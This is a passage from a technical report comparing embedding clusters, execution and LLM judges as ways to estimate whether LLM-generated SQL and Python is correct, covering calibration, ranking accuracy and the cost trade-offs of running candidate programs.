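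Cosine similarity does much worse as a probability of correctness than as a ranking. On SQL, its calibration error is between 0.51 and 0.76, compared with 0.12 to 0.26 for the equivalence rate.

The formula for the score helps to explain this. Bouchard and colleagues rescale the average similarity so that it runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1 + \overline{\cos}}{2}$$

Two programs with a cosine similarity of zero, which would be very unusual for answers to the same request, still get a score of 0.5. An average similarity of 0.90 gives a score of 0.95.

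The average scores can be inferred from the published results. If a score is too high in every confidence bucket, its calibration error is simply the average score minus the accuracy. Adding the error to the accuracy then recovers the average score:

| Model | Accuracy on SQL | Calibration error | Inferred average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.96 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
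| GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

If this inference is right, the score stays near 0.95 whether a model solves 45% of the problems or 21%. Samples for the same request are so similar that wrong queries don't lower the score much.

Removing the rescaling would still leave calibration errors between 0.48 and 0.72, because the inferred scores correspond to raw similarities between about 0.88 and 0.93.

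On Python, the cosine score is always near 0.95, so its calibration error is low for models that solve most of the problems. The error is 0.04 for both Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash, the two strongest models, which solve 91% and 87% of the problems. For GPT-4o-mini, which solves 51%, it is 0.43. A user who tested the score only on a strong model and easy tasks could therefore wrongly conclude that it is well calibrated.

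For Gemini-2.5-Pro on Python, the equivalence rate has an error of 0.20, compared with 0.04 for cosine similarity. Because the model's accuracy is 0.91, an error that large must come mainly from scores that are too low. One likely cause is that the judge labels equivalent programs as different. Another is that the samples, drawn at a temperature of 1, include mistakes that the main answer avoids.

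Results from past requests could calibrate the score, as they can for a share, but they would not improve the ranking. If scores of 0.96 and 0.97 both turn out to mean a 40% chance of being right, calibration would make both scores accurate but would not help a user decide which query to check.

These calibration errors do not apply to the largest-cluster share, because a similarity threshold can produce very different shares even when the similarities fall within a narrow range.

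### Entropy of embedding clusters

*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation* makes the most direct comparison between embedding clusters and execution. It groups the same samples by five methods, computes the entropy of each grouping and measures how strongly that entropy correlates with correctness on LiveCodeBench. Running the programs gave the strongest correlation for all four models compared, while clustering by embeddings, entailment or symbolic execution generally gave much weaker correlations. The paper shows these results in a chart, without exact values.

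Pooling samples from two models strengthened the correlation between agreement and correctness for nearly every combination of grouping method and model. A second model can therefore make poor clusters more informative, although grouping by execution results still worked better.

Ren and colleagues also found embedding clusters much weaker than execution. They drew 100 samples per task from each of eight models, clustered the programs by CodeBERT embeddings and computed the entropy. They compared this with their execution-based score and with the entropy of clusters based on overlapping text. Averaging their AUROC results over the eight models gives:

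| Tasks | Execution | Text overlap | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval: completing functions | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| MBPP: writing short programs | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| QuixBugs: repairing faulty programs | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| CodeNet: translating between languages | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Embedding agreement predicted correctness better than execution in only one of the 32 combinations of model and task set, by 0.684 to 0.677 on QuixBugs, which has just 40 problems. It also did worse on average than text overlap on three of the four task sets.

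The results for translation are below 0.5, so the embedding score does worse than guessing. This does not mean that the analyst should trust scattered samples more than consistent ones. For the AUROC, a task counts as solved if at least one of the 100 samples passes. If a model writes a correct program 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 samples passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} = 0.994$$

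so the task almost always counts as solved, even though a user who receives one program will usually get a wrong one. Varied attempts also make it more likely that one of them succeeds. This definition therefore rewards some of the disagreement that a confidence score is supposed to treat as a warning.

Ren and colleagues also used a measure that avoids this problem, the rank correlation between each score and Pass@1, the chance that a single program is correct. A useful uncertainty score should have a strongly negative correlation. On translation, the embedding score's correlations range from −0.33 to zero, so most have the right sign but are weak. Across all 32 combinations, they range from −0.48 to 0.05, compared with −0.99 to −0.50 for execution. Embedding clusters do poorly on both measures, but they look actively misleading only under the definition based on 100 attempts.

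### Results that do not isolate embeddings

An early version of Sharma and David's *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* applied two uncertainty methods designed for ordinary language to code and found no significant correlation with correctness. The work did not test embeddings, though it is easy to misread that way. For GPT-3.5 on easy LiveCodeBench problems, the two methods' correlations were −0.04 and −0.02. Grouping the programs with symbolic execution gave −0.56 when the programs were weighted by token probabilities and −0.51 when they were weighted equally.

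These figures do not show how well a code embedding model would have done, although a later version of the abstract attributes the missing correlation to learned embeddings. In the early version, which gives the figures, the method based on semantic entropy grouped programs with an entailment model, and the original form of the other method compares words.

The correlations for symbolic execution are also hard to compare with those from other studies, because the formula differs from ordinary entropy. Sharma and David add up the negative logarithms of the cluster probabilities without weighting them:

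$$H = -\sum_c \log p(c)$$

With five equally weighted samples and natural logarithms, the score is 1.83 for a 4–1 split and 1.43 for a 3–2 split, so the set with more agreement looks more uncertain. Ordinary entropy gives 0.50 and 0.67, which is the expected order. Because a single stray program can raise the score sharply, the correlation might change if ordinary entropy were used instead.

In early work on similarity between samples, Li and colleagues generated 20 programs per problem with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. They found that the programs' average similarity was higher on problems the model could solve, whether they compared text, syntax, data flow or embeddings. Their system, HonestCoder, combines the four measures in a weighted sum, with weights tuned on training data. On 2,265 Python and Java problems with four open models, they report an AUROC 27.79% higher than that of the best competing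 method.

That gain came from the combination, so it does not show how much the embeddings contributed. The result is also hard to compare with tests of a single returned answer, because a problem counts as solved if any of the 20 programs passes.

### Why the studies reach different results

The embedding model is one likely reason. CodeBERT, which Ren and colleagues used, dates from 2020, and its developers trained it mainly to fill in hidden tokens and spot replaced ones. The Jina model in the functional entropy study was built to compare pieces of code. In an example from Ren and colleagues, CodeBERT tightly groups programs that find the largest number in a list with programs that find the smallest. A newer model might do better than their results suggest, although even much newer models have trouble with changed comparisons.

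The mix of problems may matter just as much. LiveCodeBench ranges from easy exercises to hard contest problems. Models get hard problems wrong more often, and hard problems also need longer programs, which vary more in their text. An embedding score could therefore rank answers well by tracking problem difficulty, even if it doesn't detect any difference in how the sampled programs behave.

Suppose half the problems are easy and the model solves 90% of them, while it solves 30% of the hard ones. Three quarters of the correct answers then come from easy problems, and seven eighths of the incorrect ones come from hard problems. If a score only distinguishes easy problems from hard ones, and ties count as half, its AUROC is

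$$0.75 \times 0.875 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.75 \times 0.125 + 0.25 \times 0.875) = 0.81$$

This invented score matches or beats the cosine score for every model on Python, but it would be useless to an analyst whose requests are all about equally hard, because it would give every request the same confidence. The published cosine results do not separate easy problems from hard ones, so we can't tell how much of the AUROC comes from difficulty. By contrast, Sharma and David report that the correlation for symbolic clusters stayed fairly stable when they analyzed easy, medium and hard problems separately.

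The Java results may show what happens when problems vary less in difficulty. The Java problems are all short, and every method has a lower AUROC on them than on the Python problems. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Java's rigid boilerplate makes the samples less varied. Another possible cause is that some of the translated Java problems have unclear descriptions or faulty tests, so samples could agree on a reasonable answer that the tests reject. This would help explain why the five models solve between 51% and 91% of the Python problems but all solve between 48% and 57% of the Java ones.

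Turning similarities into clusters can also discard information. If the threshold is 0.95, average similarities of 0.96 and 0.99 may both give a share of 1.0, even if the samples averaging 0.96 are wrong more often. Bouchard and colleagues report a parallel result with an entailment model. On Python, clusters based on its judgements had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53 for four of the five models. The entailment model's estimated probability that two programs do not contradict each other, used without clustering, had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.71. On SQL, clusters scored 0.47 to 0.58 and the probabilities scored 0.67 to 0.79.

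Embeddings could lose information in the same way, because most samples for one request lie close together. An analyst who only wants to decide which queries to check first should therefore compare average similarity with largest-cluster share on her own past requests.

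## What embedding saves compared with running the candidates

Embedding clusters predict correct code less well than clusters based on execution, so the reason to use them is that they can save money, waiting time or engineering work, or avoid the risk of running unknown code.

### What each method pays for

Every method has to generate the $n$ samples first, at a cost of $g$ each. What follows differs:

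| Method | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Embedding | $ng + ne + \frac{n(n-1)}{2}d$ |
| Execution with $m$ tests | $ng + t + s + nmr$ |
| Equivalence judge | $ng + kj$, where $n-1 \le k \le \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$ |

Embedding one program takes $e$ units of compute, and computing one distance takes $d$. Execution needs test inputs ($t$), an environment ($s$) and $nm$ runs ($r$ each). If every candidate changes a codebase that has to be rebuilt, part of the set-up must be repeated for each one. A judge needs $k$ calls ($j$ each), where $k$ is smallest when all the programs match and largest when they all differ.

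Embedding takes little compute because the model processes a finished program in one pass, whereas a generator needs a pass for every token. Computing the distances between embeddings adds very little, since even 256 samples, the most that Ontalvilla and colleagues used, make only 32,640 pairs. They clustered the samples on a CPU but ran the embedding model on a GPU, and they warn that embedding many samples or long outputs can require substantial compute and storage.

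Generation costs the same in all three rows. Ignoring the distances, embedding therefore saves $t + s + nmr - ne$ compared with execution.

This overstates the saving when the user accepts the answer. The hospital analyst wants a number, so she still has to spend an hour running the query she chose by its embedding. She saves nine of the ten hours, or all ten if she abstains.

### Short functions are cheap to run

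For short programs, the model calls take up most of the time, as Ravuri and Amarasinghe note, and prices lead to the same conclusion. According to Bouchard and colleagues, ten Python samples from GPT-4o cost \$0.036, or \$0.0036 each. If running a candidate costs $x$, leaving out execution saves this fraction of the total:

$$\frac{nx}{ng + nx} = \frac{x}{g + x}$$

The percentage saved by embedding candidates instead of running them doesn't depend on the number of samples. If running each candidate costs an illustrative \$0.0001, embedding saves 2.7% of the combined cost of generation and execution. At \$0.50 per candidate, it saves 99%. Execution costs more than generation once running a candidate costs more than \$0.0036.

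The two illustrative figures, \$0.0001 and \$0.50, can be converted to computing time using the rates on OpenAI's *Flagship models* price page. A hosted container (an isolated environment for running code) costs \$0.03 per 20 minutes with 1 GB of memory and \$1.92 with 64 GB. So \$0.0001 buys four seconds in the small container, enough for 20 tests of 0.2 seconds each, and \$0.50 buys about five minutes in the large one.

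For short functions, writing the tests may cost more than running them. Ravuri and Amarasinghe's published algorithm makes a separate model call for each test input. If each call cost as much as writing a program, 20 inputs would cost \$0.072, twice as much as the ten samples. Asking for all the inputs in one call avoids most of that expense.

Drawing fewer samples also saves more than skipping execution. Cutting the sample from ten to five saves \$0.018, while skipping ten runs at \$0.0001 each saves \$0.001. Bouchard and colleagues found that five samples usually ranked answers almost as well as ten, with AUROCs within 0.01 to 0.02 of each other. But a share based on five samples can change only in steps of 0.2.

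### Large databases and test suites

The resources needed to run a database query range from almost none to a great deal. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at Text-to-"Big SQL"?* (Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas, 2026) reports timings for ten language models on eight questions about small databases. The stage that ran the query took 8% to 21% of the total time. Even that share seems to include some waiting for the model, since the stage lasted about 0.9 seconds with GPT-4o and 9 seconds with Gemini 3 Pro.

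Running the candidates can take much more time and money when the dataset is large. Eizaguirre and colleagues cite a run time of 132 seconds for TPC-H, a standard set of business queries, on roughly 100 GB of data in Amazon's Athena service. Running that workload ten times in sequence would take 22 minutes. They stopped their own system after its first query because repeated attempts on large data can be expensive.

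*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) measured the database fees that 14 models ran up on data-analysis tasks, using a 941 GB database of a simulated food delivery company. At Google BigQuery's price of \$6.25 per TiB scanned, 9,869 runs cost \$6,160 in database fees, compared with \$14,502 for the models. The average database bill per task ranged from \$0.25 to \$1.63, depending on the model. The database accounted for 92% of the total cost for GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, and 15% for Claude Opus 5.5.

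These bills cover many different queries per task, not ten versions of one query. Tomitsuka and colleagues capped each query at 20 GiB, which costs \$0.12, so ten versions at the cap would cost \$1.22. Most queries from one of the models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scanned about 0.7 GB, and ten of those would cost about \$0.04. An analyst therefore needs to know how much data her query reads to judge whether running it is expensive.

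Testing sampled candidates for a software project can take thousands of test runs. *DeNovoSWE* (2026) collects 4,818 tasks in which a model writes a whole code repository. The median task has 79 unit tests, the average is 205 and the maximum is 8,903. Testing ten candidates for the median task would take 790 test runs. Unit tests often take milliseconds, so a large number of them doesn't necessarily take long to run.

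Time limits give only an upper bound on how long runs take. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (2025), which tests how well AI systems build environments for software projects, allows 30 minutes to build an environment and 45 minutes for a test run, on a machine with 32 processor cores. If ten candidates each used the full 45 minutes, running them one after another would take 7.5 hours and cost \$43 in OpenAI's largest container.

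A project's own test suite also includes the expected results, so unlike embeddings, it can reject a program even when all ten samples share its mistake.

### Delay, engineering work and side effects

Running candidates in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Ten one-hour queries could finish in an hour on ten separate machines, but on one busy hospital database they would slow each other down. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark for debugging distributed systems, runs its cases one at a time to keep them from competing for resources. It allows up to 30 minutes for set-up and 5 minutes to reproduce each fault.

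Judge calls can also run in parallel. The judge can compare every program with the first one at once, then compare those that didn't match with the next representative, and so on. The delay therefore depends more on the number of clusters than on the number of calls, while embedding needs only one round.

Much of the engineering work, such as building a sandbox, comes before the first candidate runs. Results may also vary between runs because of factors such as timing or random numbers. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), a large collection of programming tasks, runs each project's full test suite three times per task and keeps only tasks whose results don't change. In a confidence estimate, unstable results would cause false splits, since two copies of the same program could produce different outputs. Running every candidate three times to catch this would triple the compute needed to run the candidates.

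Set-up for running the candidates usually happens once per project. If it takes two days of work and serves a thousand requests, it adds about a minute to each. For a single request to an unfamiliar system, those two days may be the main reason not to run the candidates.

Embedding also needs preparation. The analyst, for example, needed a small copy of the database to choose her similarity threshold. Ten new queries would finish on that copy in a minute or two, so embedding them instead saves little time. The copy may, however, lack rare cases on which two queries differ.

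Avoiding side effects may matter more than saving compute. Suppose each of ten candidates has an independent 1% chance of deleting records it shouldn't. Running all ten on the live system gives a 9.6% chance of at least one accident, while choosing one by its embedding and running only that one gives about 1%. The chosen program can still be unsafe even if its cluster contains a high share of the samples, because a deletion command without its filter may have an embedding very similar to that of the correct command.

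### What a judge costs

Bouchard and colleagues report the cost of using Gemini-2.5-Flash to judge one main answer and ten further samples. The lower figure is for 10 calls and the higher is for 55.

| Model and language | Ten samples | Judging | Judging relative to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SQL | \$0.406 | \$0.003–0.016 | 1–4% |
| GPT-4o, Python | \$0.036 | \$0.002–0.010 | 6–28% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, Python | \$0.073 | \$0.005–0.025 | 7–34% |
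| GPT-4o-mini, Python | \$0.002 | \$0.002–0.009 | 100–450% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, Python | \$0.005 | \$0.009–0.050 | 180–1,000% |

They conclude that judging generally costs about as much as sampling, or less, which holds for expensive generators. But in 7 of their 15 model-language combinations, the higher judging cost exceeds the sampling cost, and in 3 of those the lower one does too.

Judging is relatively expensive for Flash-Lite because its samples are cheap and its programs seem to be long. At the judge's price of \$0.30 per million input tokens, the published costs imply about 3,000 tokens per comparison for Flash-Lite and 600 to 700 for GPT-4o.

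The price of the judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, hadn't changed in late November 2026, according to Google Cloud. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash would cost more, at \$0.75 per million input tokens until the end of 2026 and \$1.50 after that, which is five times the price of Gemini-2.5-Flash. Google also bills reasoning as output, so if Gemini-2.5-Flash wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, 45 comparisons would cost an extra \$0.056.

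The next table uses late 2026 prices for a hypothetical request with a 500-token prompt and ten 400-token programs. It assumes that each comparison takes 1,000 input tokens and that no model writes out its reasoning. GPT-6.2 Sol and the more expensive GPT-6.2 Astra are OpenAI models.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ten samples from GPT-6.2 Sol | \$0.050 |
| Ten samples from GPT-6.2 Astra | \$0.200 |
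| Ten embeddings from Gemini Embedding 2 | \$0.0008 |
| 9 to 45 comparisons by Gemini-2.5-Flash | \$0.003–0.014 |
| 9 to 45 comparisons by Gemini 3.8 Flash | \$0.007–0.034 |
| A list of test inputs from GPT-6.2 Sol | \$0.005 |
| Five minutes in the smallest OpenAI container | \$0.0075 |

Execution costs \$0.0125 here, mostly because OpenAI charges for at least five minutes per container session. Embedding therefore saves about one cent per request, or 19% of the total cost with GPT-6.2 Sol, but few users would accept less reliable confidence scores to save a cent.

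Embedding is cheaper than judging mainly because the embedding model reads each program only once. Gemini Embedding 2 costs \$0.20 per million tokens, not much less than the judge's \$0.30. But the judge reads two programs in every comparison, so for ten samples it reads a program between 18 and 90 times.

When prompts are long, caching them can save far more than changing how the candidates are compared. GPT-4o's SQL samples probably cost so much because their prompts describe a whole database. With GPT-6.2 Sol, sending a 20,000-token prompt ten times costs \$0.40. Storing it once in OpenAI's cache and reading it nine times costs about \$0.07.

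### Running only some of the candidates

Embeddings can also reduce the number of runs. The analyst clusters the ten queries first, then runs the representative of the largest cluster and a few other members. If they all return the same result, she accepts the answer. If they don't, she runs the rest or abstains.

Suppose a fraction $f$ of a large cluster behaves differently from its representative. The chance that $k$ randomly chosen members all miss the difference is

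$$(1-f)^k$$

If a fraction $f = 0.3$ of a cluster's programs differ from its representative, the chance that five randomly chosen members all miss them is $0.7^5$, or about 0.17. With nine members, it falls below 0.05. The chance is lower in a small cluster because the analyst never picks the same program twice. If three programs in a cluster of ten differ from the representative, five of the other nine all miss them only about 5% of the time. But she has then run six of the ten programs, counting the representative. With 100 samples and a cluster of 70, she runs six programs instead of 100, so partial execution saves most when there are many samples.

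The formula assumes that the tests expose any difference. If all the differing members behave the same way and the tests have only an even chance of revealing the difference, the chance of a miss rises from 0.17 to 0.58. Running more members hardly helps in that case, so the analyst needs better tests.

In the earlier example of ten Python functions, the largest embedding cluster held seven loops, four of them with the faulty `<=`, and the method returned a faulty one. Running that loop and two of the other six, chosen at random, on a list that contains a 30 reveals the disagreement 80% of the time. Running one of the recursive functions as well brings the total to four runs instead of ten, and helps find false splits because that function returns the same count as the correct loops.

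Embeddings can also help choose which pairs of programs go to a judge, but it is safer to skip the judge only when two programs are identical after formatting. A rule that treats very similar programs as equivalent and very different ones as distinct, and sends only the pairs in between to the judge, would count programs that differ only in `<` and `<=` as equivalent, because they are among the most similar pairs. Bouchard and colleagues suggest but did not test a different combination, in which a judge forms the clusters and generated tests check its low-confidence verdicts.

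For slow queries, partial execution can save a lot. Suppose the analyst has 100 requests, with ten one-hour queries for each:

| Approach | Database hours |
|---|---|
| Run every query | 1,000 |
| Abstain on the 30 requests with the lowest shares, and run three queries for each of the others | 210 |
| Abstain on the same 30, and run only the chosen query for each of the others | 70 |

If 20 of the 70 requests in the middle row show a disagreement and she runs the remaining seven queries for each, the total rises to 350 hours. Some of the 30 rejected requests may have had correct answers that the embeddings split across several clusters. Running one query from each of the two largest clusters would recover some of those answers.

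### When the saving is worth it

A cheaper check can cost more overall if it lets through more wrong answers. Eizaguirre and colleagues estimate the cost of getting one valid query result as $C/p$, where $C$ is the cost of an attempt and $p$ is the chance that it succeeds. At a success rate of 50%, the user pays for two attempts on average. This assumes that the user notices every failure and tries again, so it leaves out the loss when a query silently returns the wrong rows and somebody acts on them.

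Let $L$ be the cost of accepting a wrong answer and $H$ the cost of rejecting a correct one, such as the time it takes to write the query by hand. For each method, let $w$ be the fraction of all requests that end in a wrong accepted answer, and $v$ the fraction that end in a correct rejected one. Running the candidates is worth an extra cost of $\Delta$ per request if

$$\Delta < L\,(w_{\text{embed}} - w_{\text{run}}) + H\,(v_{\text{embed}} - v_{\text{run}})$$

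Suppose that on 100 past requests, embedding accepts 6 wrong answers and rejects 15 correct ones, while execution accepts 2 wrong answers and rejects 10 correct ones. A wrong number in a report costs \$200 to correct, and writing a query by hand costs \$20. The right-hand side is \$200 × 0.04 + \$20 × 0.05, or \$9 per request.

In that case the analyst should run short functions, which cost about a cent. She should also run ten BigQuery queries at the 20 GiB cap, since the nine extra runs cost \$1.10. She should not run all nine extra 45-minute tests in OpenAI's largest container, because they would cost \$39. For the hospital's one-hour queries, running every candidate is worthwhile only if an hour of database time costs less than a dollar.

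The same rule applies to partial execution, using its error rates instead of those for full execution. Two extra runs may be worthwhile when ten are not, if the two catch most of the wrong answers that ten would.

The analyst has to estimate the error rates from her own requests, and small samples make the result unreliable. In this example, 4 of the 100 requests account for \$8 of the \$9. Another hundred requests might show a much smaller difference, or none.

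When a mistake is expensive enough, the price of running the candidates hardly matters. Tomitsuka and colleagues asked models to cut \$9.6 million from courier bonuses at a simulated company. Claude Opus 5.5's plan and a plan from GPT-6 Astra both met the budget target, but after side effects the first saved the company \$3.09 million and the second lost it \$86,281. If accepting the worse plan costs the difference, about \$3.2 million, then preventing that mistake once in 100,000 requests is worth about \$32 per request.

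But running the candidates is worth that much only if comparing their outputs would catch the mistake. Errors that all the samples share add equally to $w_{\text{embed}}$ and $w_{\text{run}}$ and cancel out of the rule, so however serious these errors are, they don't justify running the candidates just to see whether they agree.
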